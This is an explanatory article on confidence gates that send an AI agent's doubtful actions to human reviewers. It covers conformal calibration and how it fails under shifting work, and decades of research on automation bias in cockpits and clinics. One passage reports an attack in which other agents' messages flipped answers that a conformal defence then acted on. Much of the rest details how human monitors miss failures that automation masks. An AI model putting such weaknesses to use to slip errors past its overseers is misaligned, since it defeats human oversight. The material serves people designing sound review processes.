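
A related method, conformal risk control, provides the limit a gate needs on errors among passed actions. The company tries different thresholds on labelled cases. For each, it counts the errors that would have passed and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It then chooses the lowest threshold whose limit is no higher than the error rate it will accept. If it will accept 5% and wants 95% confidence in the limit, it needs at least 59 passed cases even if none is wrong, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

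Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the past and new cases could be shuffled together without changing the probability of any ordering. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) gives calibrating on one year's exam and testing on the next as a simple example of how this fails. An agent's work can break the assumption when new tasks arrive, when each step depends on earlier ones, or when a company calibrates on its review queue, which has no cases from above the threshold. In the payment example, a gate certified to keep errors below 5% on the old work would have an error rate of 8.4% after the change.

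Salem and colleagues tested such a guarantee on a changed mix of questions. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of trials. Without the change, it did so in 11% of trials. That is still above the intended 5%, but some of the excess may be noise because each trial tested only about 586 questions. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced the 47% to zero. This works when the company knows the groups in advance and has labels for each, including for confident cases.

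A weighted conformal method is meant to correct for a new mix of cases without new labels. It weights each past case by how much more common that kind of case has become. If a type of payment grows from 1% of cases to 20%, each past example counts twenty times, so the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. If the type is new, there are no past examples to weight. Salem and colleagues tried weighting when they moved a threshold from MMLU-Pro to their science questions. With weights, Llama-3.1-8B could answer 38% of the questions, compared with 29% without them and 70% with a threshold fitted to 500 labelled science questions.

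Weighting also assumes that the same input still gets the same score and has the same right answer. A new refund policy can change the right answer, and messages from other agents can change the score. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied models that were calibrated while answering alone and then read other agents' answers before giving their own. The messages changed the models' scores even though the questions stayed the same, so there was no change in the inputs for weighting to correct. The paper also tested an attack on an existing conformal defence that decides whether a group of agents should act or escalate. Among questions where the attack had flipped the answer, the defence acted on the attacker's answer 12% of the time when it pooled several models, and 71% with Qwen2.5-32B alone.

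*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends online conformal methods for data that aren't exchangeable. These methods keep adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive. In a simple version, a gate with a 5% target error rate could raise its threshold by 0.0019 after each passed action that turns out wrong and lower it by 0.0001 after each one that turns out right. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of passed actions are wrong. Such methods can keep the long-run error rate near its target even as the work changes, but they don't guarantee that any particular month or type of task will meet it.

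They also need the outcomes of passed actions. If labels came only from the review queue, the threshold in the payment example would stay at 0.95. Adding labels for the passed payments would raise it past 0.97 within a few hundred payments, but all 9,000 would then go to a person, including the 7,200 the agent handles well. The old and new payments have the same score, so no single threshold can separate them. The company would need a separate threshold for the new type, or a rule that sends all payments of that type to review.

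## What did aviation learn about people who monitor reliable automation?

Sending the new payments to a person helps only if that person notices which ones are wrong. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in cockpits and industrial control rooms, where automation does the routine work and people have to notice when it fails. In their experiments, people often missed the failures of automation that usually worked. They also followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

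### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined how work is divided between people and automation in process plants and on flight decks. Designers may automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they still leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are often rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets practice from doing the routine work.

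An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner again. These operators usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

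The refund shop could have the same problem. An employee who used to process a hundred refunds a day knows what an ordinary damage photo looks like. An employee hired after the agent takes over the ordinary cases will see only the doubtful ones and have little to compare them with.

Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who steps in suddenly must decide with far less information.

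Watching for failures is hard too. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer uses more information and decides faster than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens, only judge whether the results look acceptable.

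The automation may also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control it. Bainbridge therefore recommends automatic systems that fail obviously. A confidently wrong agent doesn't fail obviously, because its bad refund looks just like the good ones.

### Missed failures and wrong advice

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched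 between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently with either routine. This suggests that much of the problem comes from having something else to do. It doesn't refute the half-hour limit on vigilance, because the sessions lasted only half an hour.

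An experiment that Skitka described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, separated the two kinds of error that make up automation bias. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the rest had only the map and gauges.

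The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students who had the aid knew it could make both kinds of mistake and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
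| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid still did more good than harm. People who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events, but about two fewer when it was silent and four fewer when it was wrong. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see a five-point improvement and could easily overlook the new errors.

On average, students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain those errors. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

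Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran flight scenarios with professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, and the pilots made both kinds of error too. Making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Those who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so a company that asks its reviewers why they approved a bad payment should treat their answers with caution.

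### Attention, training and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes both kinds of error largely to attention. A person with several tasks tends to neglect the one the automation usually handles well, which is a sensible way to divide limited attention until the automation fails. Similarly, a person who gets an instruction from the automation may not look at the instrument that contradicts it, or may look without taking in what it shows.

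The difference between single and multiple tasks in the 1993 experiment supports this explanation, but Skitka's results fit it less well. Students with the aid steered no better than the others and found the work just as difficult, so whatever attention they withdrew from the gauges did not visibly improve anything else. Their feeling that the gauges were the aid's responsibility may also have mattered.

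If attention is the main problem, telling people to be careful should have only a limited effect. Skitka tested several remedies on 144 more students, who worked in crews of one or two. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some were also taught how automation bias leads to errors. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Neither the word on the screen nor a second person made a difference. Students who were free to check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those ordered to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the lesson about automation bias clearly helped, though students who received it still followed 2.59. The lesson had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

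The result for pairs is a reason not to assume that two approvals are twice as safe as one. It is weaker evidence against the value of an independent second review, because the partners shared a screen and the second partner also had multiplication problems to solve.

### The cost of automating more of the decision

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how these problems change as automation takes on more of a task. It divided the task into four stages, which were gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation could take on more by covering more stages or by doing more of the work within one.

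More automation was generally associated with better performance while it worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). People with more automation also tended to know less about the state of the system they were supervising, though that result varied a lot between experiments.

The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared one kind of system with the other, the two correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The second figure is weak evidence, because only two of those experiments measured performance after a breakdown. If the pattern is real, it is a concern for the refund queue, where the agent has already chosen the action.

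An experiment on icing had a similar result. Ice on an aircraft can make the wing or tail stall, so that it no longer produces enough lift. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches with no decision aid, with an aid that described the icing, or with one that told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the aid gave commands. A screen that shows the order record and the return policy first would be closer to the descriptive aid than one that opens with "Approve $420 refund".

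### Showing pilots the system's confidence

The closest precedent for a confidence gate is another icing experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and respond to icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw the aid's confidence, which it updated continually.

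The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Since both groups had information about reliability, the benefit came from knowing when to trust the aid, which pilots couldn't learn from an overall figure. This is good evidence for showing a reviewer the agent's confidence, provided the confidence is usually higher for right actions than for wrong ones.

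The pilots' advantage also came partly from being able to correct their mistakes. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft handle worse and try something else. An employee who approves a wrong payment gets no such signal, and the money may be gone by the time anyone complains.

### Alarms that show how likely a problem is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, whereas a likelihood alarm also shows how likely it is that something is wrong, often by its colour. An escalated action with a calibrated confidence of 0.80 is like an alarm with a 20% chance of being real.

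In an early test, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people perform a tracking task while checking a set of four numbers for a signal. They found that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people using these alarms responded to fewer alarms overall but to more of the real ones, particularly when they were busy.

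In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students did arithmetic while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. When an alert appeared, the students had five seconds to repair the container or ignore the alert, and they could not inspect the container themselves. All three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and each gave 68 alerts.

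| System | Alert | Share that were real | Number shown | Number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Two alert levels | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Three alert levels | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Both likelihood alarms reduced wrong decisions, and three alert levels worked better than two. The gain came from fewer needless repairs, while the number of faulty containers people missed did not fall significantly. With three levels, about six of the 34 yellow alerts were real, and students acted on only one of the 34.

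The students were not being careless. They lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, so with nothing else to go on they were right to ignore an alert that was probably false. A confidence gate has different costs. In the payment example, an error costs twenty times as much as a review, so a payment with a 10% chance of being wrong is well worth checking. A reviewer who sees "90% confident" and reacts as the students did to a yellow alert would approve it without looking. The number would then undo the reason for the escalation. (Recent experiments on displayed AI confidence test whether reviewers do this.)

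Likelihood information doesn't always help even with the easier part of the problem. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer while watching a traffic display for aircraft that might come too close. An alert that was right about 75% of the time helped them, but adding a middle level for uncertain cases gave no overall benefit. In the first of their two experiments, the middle level sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard. This seems inconsistent with Bustamante and Bliss's finding that likelihood alarms helped most under heavy workload.

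Wickens and Colcombe also tested how sensitive the alarm should be. In one experiment it gave as many false alarms as misses, and in the other it gave four times as many false alarms as misses. Pilots became less inclined to respond to the more sensitive alarm. But they steered better and judged the traffic more accurately with it, probably because it rarely missed anything, so they didn't need to watch the traffic display while the alarm was silent.

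Raising a gate's threshold should have similar effects. Reviewers may take each escalated action less seriously, but staff will have better grounds for not checking the actions that pass. The experiment suggests this tradeoff can be worthwhile. It doesn't show how far to raise the threshold, since the pilots saw a new aircraft every ten seconds and about half were real threats.

### Do simulators exaggerate the problem?

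Jamieson and Skraaning think the selection of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis was reasonable, but they doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex work. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that no one can deduce from their parts. They would rather base design principles on research in complex settings.

The objection gives some reason to doubt the exact numbers. A student taking part for course credit loses nothing by ignoring a gauge, while a pilot may crash, so people could easily be less careful in the laboratory than at work. But automation also fails far more often in experiments than in real use. The aid in Skitka's experiment made 12 mistakes in 100 events, which frequently reminded people to check it. A reviewer whose agent fails once a month gets hardly any such reminders, and could miss more failures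 than the laboratory results suggest.

The existence of the effect is much harder to dismiss. Professional pilots made the same kinds of errors as students. Three of the 18 experiments tested experts in realistic simulations, and expertise did not noticeably change the trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during breakdowns. Skitka's second group of students again missed unannounced events and followed more than half of the wrong instructions.

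Accidents have followed the same pattern. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot kept compensating for the uneven thrust while the captain concentrated on the engine and the falling speed. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Everyone survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The captain had a competing task, and the autopilot hid the developing problem in the way Bainbridge had described two years earlier.

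Kahn and colleagues attribute other real harms to automation bias, from false legal accusations to deaths. Cases like these can't show how often automation bias occurs, because nobody investigates the flights on which the crew noticed the error in time. A company can learn from aviation that automation will probably cause its reviewers to miss some errors, but not how many.

### From the cockpit to the review queue

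A pilot monitors continuously and has to notice that something is wrong, while a confidence gate interrupts the reviewer for a decision on a particular action. When an action is escalated, the reviewer already knows where to look, which removes one of the hardest parts of monitoring. But no one monitors the actions the gate passes, whereas the students who missed unannounced events at least had the gauges in front of them.

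The half-hour limit on vigilance also applies less directly to a review queue. It comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, whereas in the payment example one in five escalated payments is wrong. But if the agent becomes much more accurate, its confidence doesn't catch up, and the company keeps the same threshold, the queue may contain only one error in a hundred. Reviewing it would then feel much more like watching a gauge that rarely moves.

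The wrong instructions in Skitka's study are a closer match for the reviewer's task. The students had a recommendation and, on the same screen, reliable evidence against it, just as an employee has the agent's proposed refund and the order record. They followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, a catch rate of 0.35. At that rate, the reviewer in the payment example would stop 70 of the 200 wrong payments in the queue and approve 130. However, the students had to respond within seconds while steering, and an employee can usually take several minutes.

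That extra time may be the reviewer's greatest advantage over a pilot. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and most refunds can wait an hour. A company loses this advantage if it sets its reviewers a quota of one case every 20 seconds, or expects them to approve payments between phone calls. Fitting approvals between calls also makes reviewers juggle competing tasks, as people did when they missed failures in the 1993 experiment.

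A pilot has usually been on the flight since take-off, but a reviewer may first see an agent's task at its fourteenth step, without knowing what the agent did in the first thirteen. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to understand what the plant was doing. If an approval screen shows only the next action, the reviewer has to reconstruct the earlier steps or, more likely, trust the agent's account of them.

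Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift to keep their skills. The shop could similarly have each employee decide a few ordinary refunds without seeing the agent's proposal. If it picked some of these at random from the refunds the agent was confident about, and compared the employee's decision with the agent's, it would also begin to collect the missing labels for refunds above the confidence threshold.

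## How does decision support change clinicians' errors?

Clinical work resembles the refund queue more closely than flying does. A doctor often gets a computer's suggestion about a single patient and has the evidence needed to check it, without having to operate an aircraft at the same time. Medical researchers have also compared clinicians who got wrong advice with clinicians who got none, so we can estimate how many mistakes the advice caused.

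### How often wrong advice misleads

In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, and pooled the results of four similar healthcare experiments. In three, clinicians interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's wrong reading. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten.

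| Experiment | Wrong decisions with computer | Wrong decisions without |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Electrocardiograms, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Electrocardiograms, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Drug orders, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians got 42% of these hard cases wrong with no advice and 54% wrong with wrong advice, so the advice accounts for only about 12 percentage points. A company setting a threshold needs the 54% figure, because it implies a catch rate of 0.46 whatever the reason for the misses. For a company deciding whether to hide the agent's proposal from the reviewer, the 12 points are a better guide to what it could gain.

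Some of the advice affected treatment as well as diagnosis. In the 2009 experiment, 17 of 56 doctors who saw the wrong reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who didn't see it.

In other studies, doctors gave an answer, had the chance to consult a decision aid, and then answered again. In the four that Goddard found, doctors switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The aids still helped on balance. In one study, 12% of answers went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers got worse. These studies had no control group, so some doctors may have changed their minds just because they took a second look.

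*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from healthcare, and found automation bias even in people with a single task. Aviation researchers had mostly thought that the bias required competing tasks, which fits the explanation that it comes from divided attention. The single tasks usually involved diagnosis, and checking the advice took a lot of mental work. This suggests that a refund outside the return window is fairly safe to send to a reviewer, who only has to check one date, while a database change that might break another department's report is much riskier. The evidence is patchy, however, because few of the 40 studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

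Newer research has confirmed the effect, but its size is still uncertain. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but clinicians agreed with it less often than with correct advice, and experts were less likely than non-experts to follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

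### Planted errors in mammograms and X-rays

The most dramatic figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

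| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, but the veterans were more than twice as likely as the beginners to resist a bad one. A hospital that watched them only when the suggestion was right would have missed this difference. A company choosing reviewers likewise has to see how they handle the agent's mistakes.

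The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Also, no one read the same images unaided, so some of the wrong ratings would probably have occurred anyway. Because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, the radiologists had more reason than usual to distrust the AI, which makes the result for beginners more worrying.

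RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that Dratsch proposed several remedies, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

Explaining individual predictions is a related remedy, but it had little benefit in a large experiment. For *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The AI predictions they saw came from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image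 marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance. Marking an X-ray may not make this kind of bias clear enough, since the clinician still has to work out that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then discount the prediction.

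In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. If only 5% of the feedback were wrong, the students would gain about 12 points overall. But a confidence gate is designed to send people the agent's worst proposals. In the queue from Alves and Vermeersch's probe, 43% of the answers were wrong, and at that error rate the same students would gain only about 3 points. Advice that helps people across all their work may therefore help much less on the cases a gate sends them.

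### Doctors given flawed language-model advice

Language models produce fluent arguments for their suggestions, which might make a wrong suggestion harder to resist than a wrong number or category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

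Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of the flawed recommendations because only three of the six cases were altered. If the second group's first-choice diagnoses were as accurate as the first group's on the three unaltered cases, they were right in only about 62% of the altered ones.

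Reading the recommendations was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read the flawed advice. The course clearly didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, but without an untrained group we can't tell whether the course helped. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from the loss of useful help.

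A second trial better separates the errors caused by bad advice from those doctors would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI tool listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, the tool ran but its output was hidden, so the researchers could count how often a doctor reached the tool's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

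When the tool was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis as the tool 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Without the second group, researchers might have attributed the whole 55.8% to the tool. The 17-point difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, since it comes from only 98 consultations.

The tool was useful overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But they weren't allowed to look anything up in either condition, which probably exaggerates the tool's benefit, and at least one author lists the tool's maker as an affiliation.

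*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found mixed effects. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists, and biased lists markedly reduced the benefit.

How much clinicians say they trust advice doesn't reliably predict whether they will follow it. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind when classifying images. The dermatologists may have been more confident in their own judgement because the task was familiar.

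### Trusting silence and obeying alarms

All of these experiments gave clinicians a suggestion. Prescribing software usually displays an alert only when it detects a problem, so both false alerts and missing alerts can mislead clinicians.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested prescribing alerts with 120 medical students in their last two years of study. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and every list of drugs contained one that was dangerous for that patient. Sometimes there were no alerts, sometimes the alerts were correct, and sometimes the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

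| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check the drug reference, and that the reference was right if the two disagreed. They could open the reference from the same screen. Most still followed the false alert, and when the software did not warn them about the dangerous drug, they missed it far more often than students without the software.

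Some of those misses may have a different cause. The faulty software always raised a false alert in the same scenario, and a student who had just removed one drug may have felt the problem was solved. An approval screen that highlights one harmless oddity in a payment could similarly distract a reviewer from the real fault.

Neither a longer, more complicated case nor an interruption changed these error rates significantly. This fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias is associated with tasks that are hard to verify. Perhaps students found even the simple cases, with three drugs each, hard to verify.

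How much people check seems to matter. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people spent a smaller share of their time viewing drug references when they had alerts, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the alerts were wrong. But as in the cockpit, people can look at the right information without taking it in, so a log showing that a reviewer opened the order record is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the order.

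Radiologists also look less carefully when a system reports no abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which AI wrongly cleared some images that showed cancer. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

### Why doctors override most alerts

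In ordinary practice, doctors dismiss alerts far more readily than those students did. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reports override rates between 49% and 96% across the studies it reviewed. This is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many unhelpful warnings stop giving each one much thought.

Clinicians appear to dismiss reminders partly because they receive so many. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians at work. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% for each additional reminder received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated. The study was observational, so sicker patients, who trigger more reminders and leave less time for each, may explain some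 of the pattern.

The relevance of alerts matters too, and a high override rate can be reasonable. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors overrode 52.6% of alerts. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts, often because the recorded allergy was no longer relevant, to 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode more than three-quarters of each kind, so the researchers couldn't have told the useful warnings from the useless ones by override rate alone.

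The same doctor can dismiss a system's alerts and still trust it when it gives none. Goddard's review draws on earlier research to distinguish compliance, which is how people respond when a system signals a problem, from reliance, which is how they behave when it signals that all is well. False alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance, and most alert systems produce many false alarms and few misses.

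Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are dangerous. The software flags 200, including 19 of the dangerous ones. Only 9.5% of the alerts are correct, but 799 of the 800 unflagged prescriptions are safe. A doctor who dismisses every alert and never rechecks an unflagged prescription will let all 20 dangerous prescriptions through, yet will be correct in the other 980 cases, so events will nearly always confirm the doctor's decisions.

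Raising the gate's threshold pushes reviewers towards this position. In the earlier payment example with a calibrated agent, escalating all 10,000 payments would cut the share of wrong ones in the queue from 20% to 4.7%, so a reviewer who always pressed "approve" would be right about 95% of the time.

### Routing patients by a model's score

Breast screening provides medicine's largest test of using a model's score to decide how much human attention a case gets. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this process or to one in which AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the higher-risk images, marks over suspicious areas.

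| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which often include cancers that screening missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its standard for showing that AI was no worse than double reading, but it didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

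The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a score can move human effort to where it is most useful. It doesn't test a confidence gate, because it routed women by their risk of cancer, not by the AI's confidence that its own decision was right, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial also changed both the number of readers and what they saw on the screen, so the extra cancers detected may be due more to the AI's marks on the images than to the routing.

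CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and its partners, comes closer to a gate because it lets the AI settle some cases alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome. From these it learns the score ranges in which clinicians tend to be more accurate than the AI, and it hands new cases in those ranges to clinicians. It doesn't need the images or a retrained model, so a hospital could add it to a system it had bought. This makes it more practical for a company with a rented agent than the joint training that Mozannar and Sontag favour.

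On records from UK breast screening, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing no more cancers, and it would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But these figures come from a simulation that combined past decisions. The clinicians had read the mammograms without CoDoC, and the simulation assumes that they would have read them the same way if the AI had deferred to them. That assumption is doubtful because in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians who knew that the AI had deferred to them missed more of the treatments that patients needed.

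### Do clinicians lose their skills?

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over the years if the AI takes over the work that built the reviewer's judgement, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The most direct medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI after introducing it, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from before and after.

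In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

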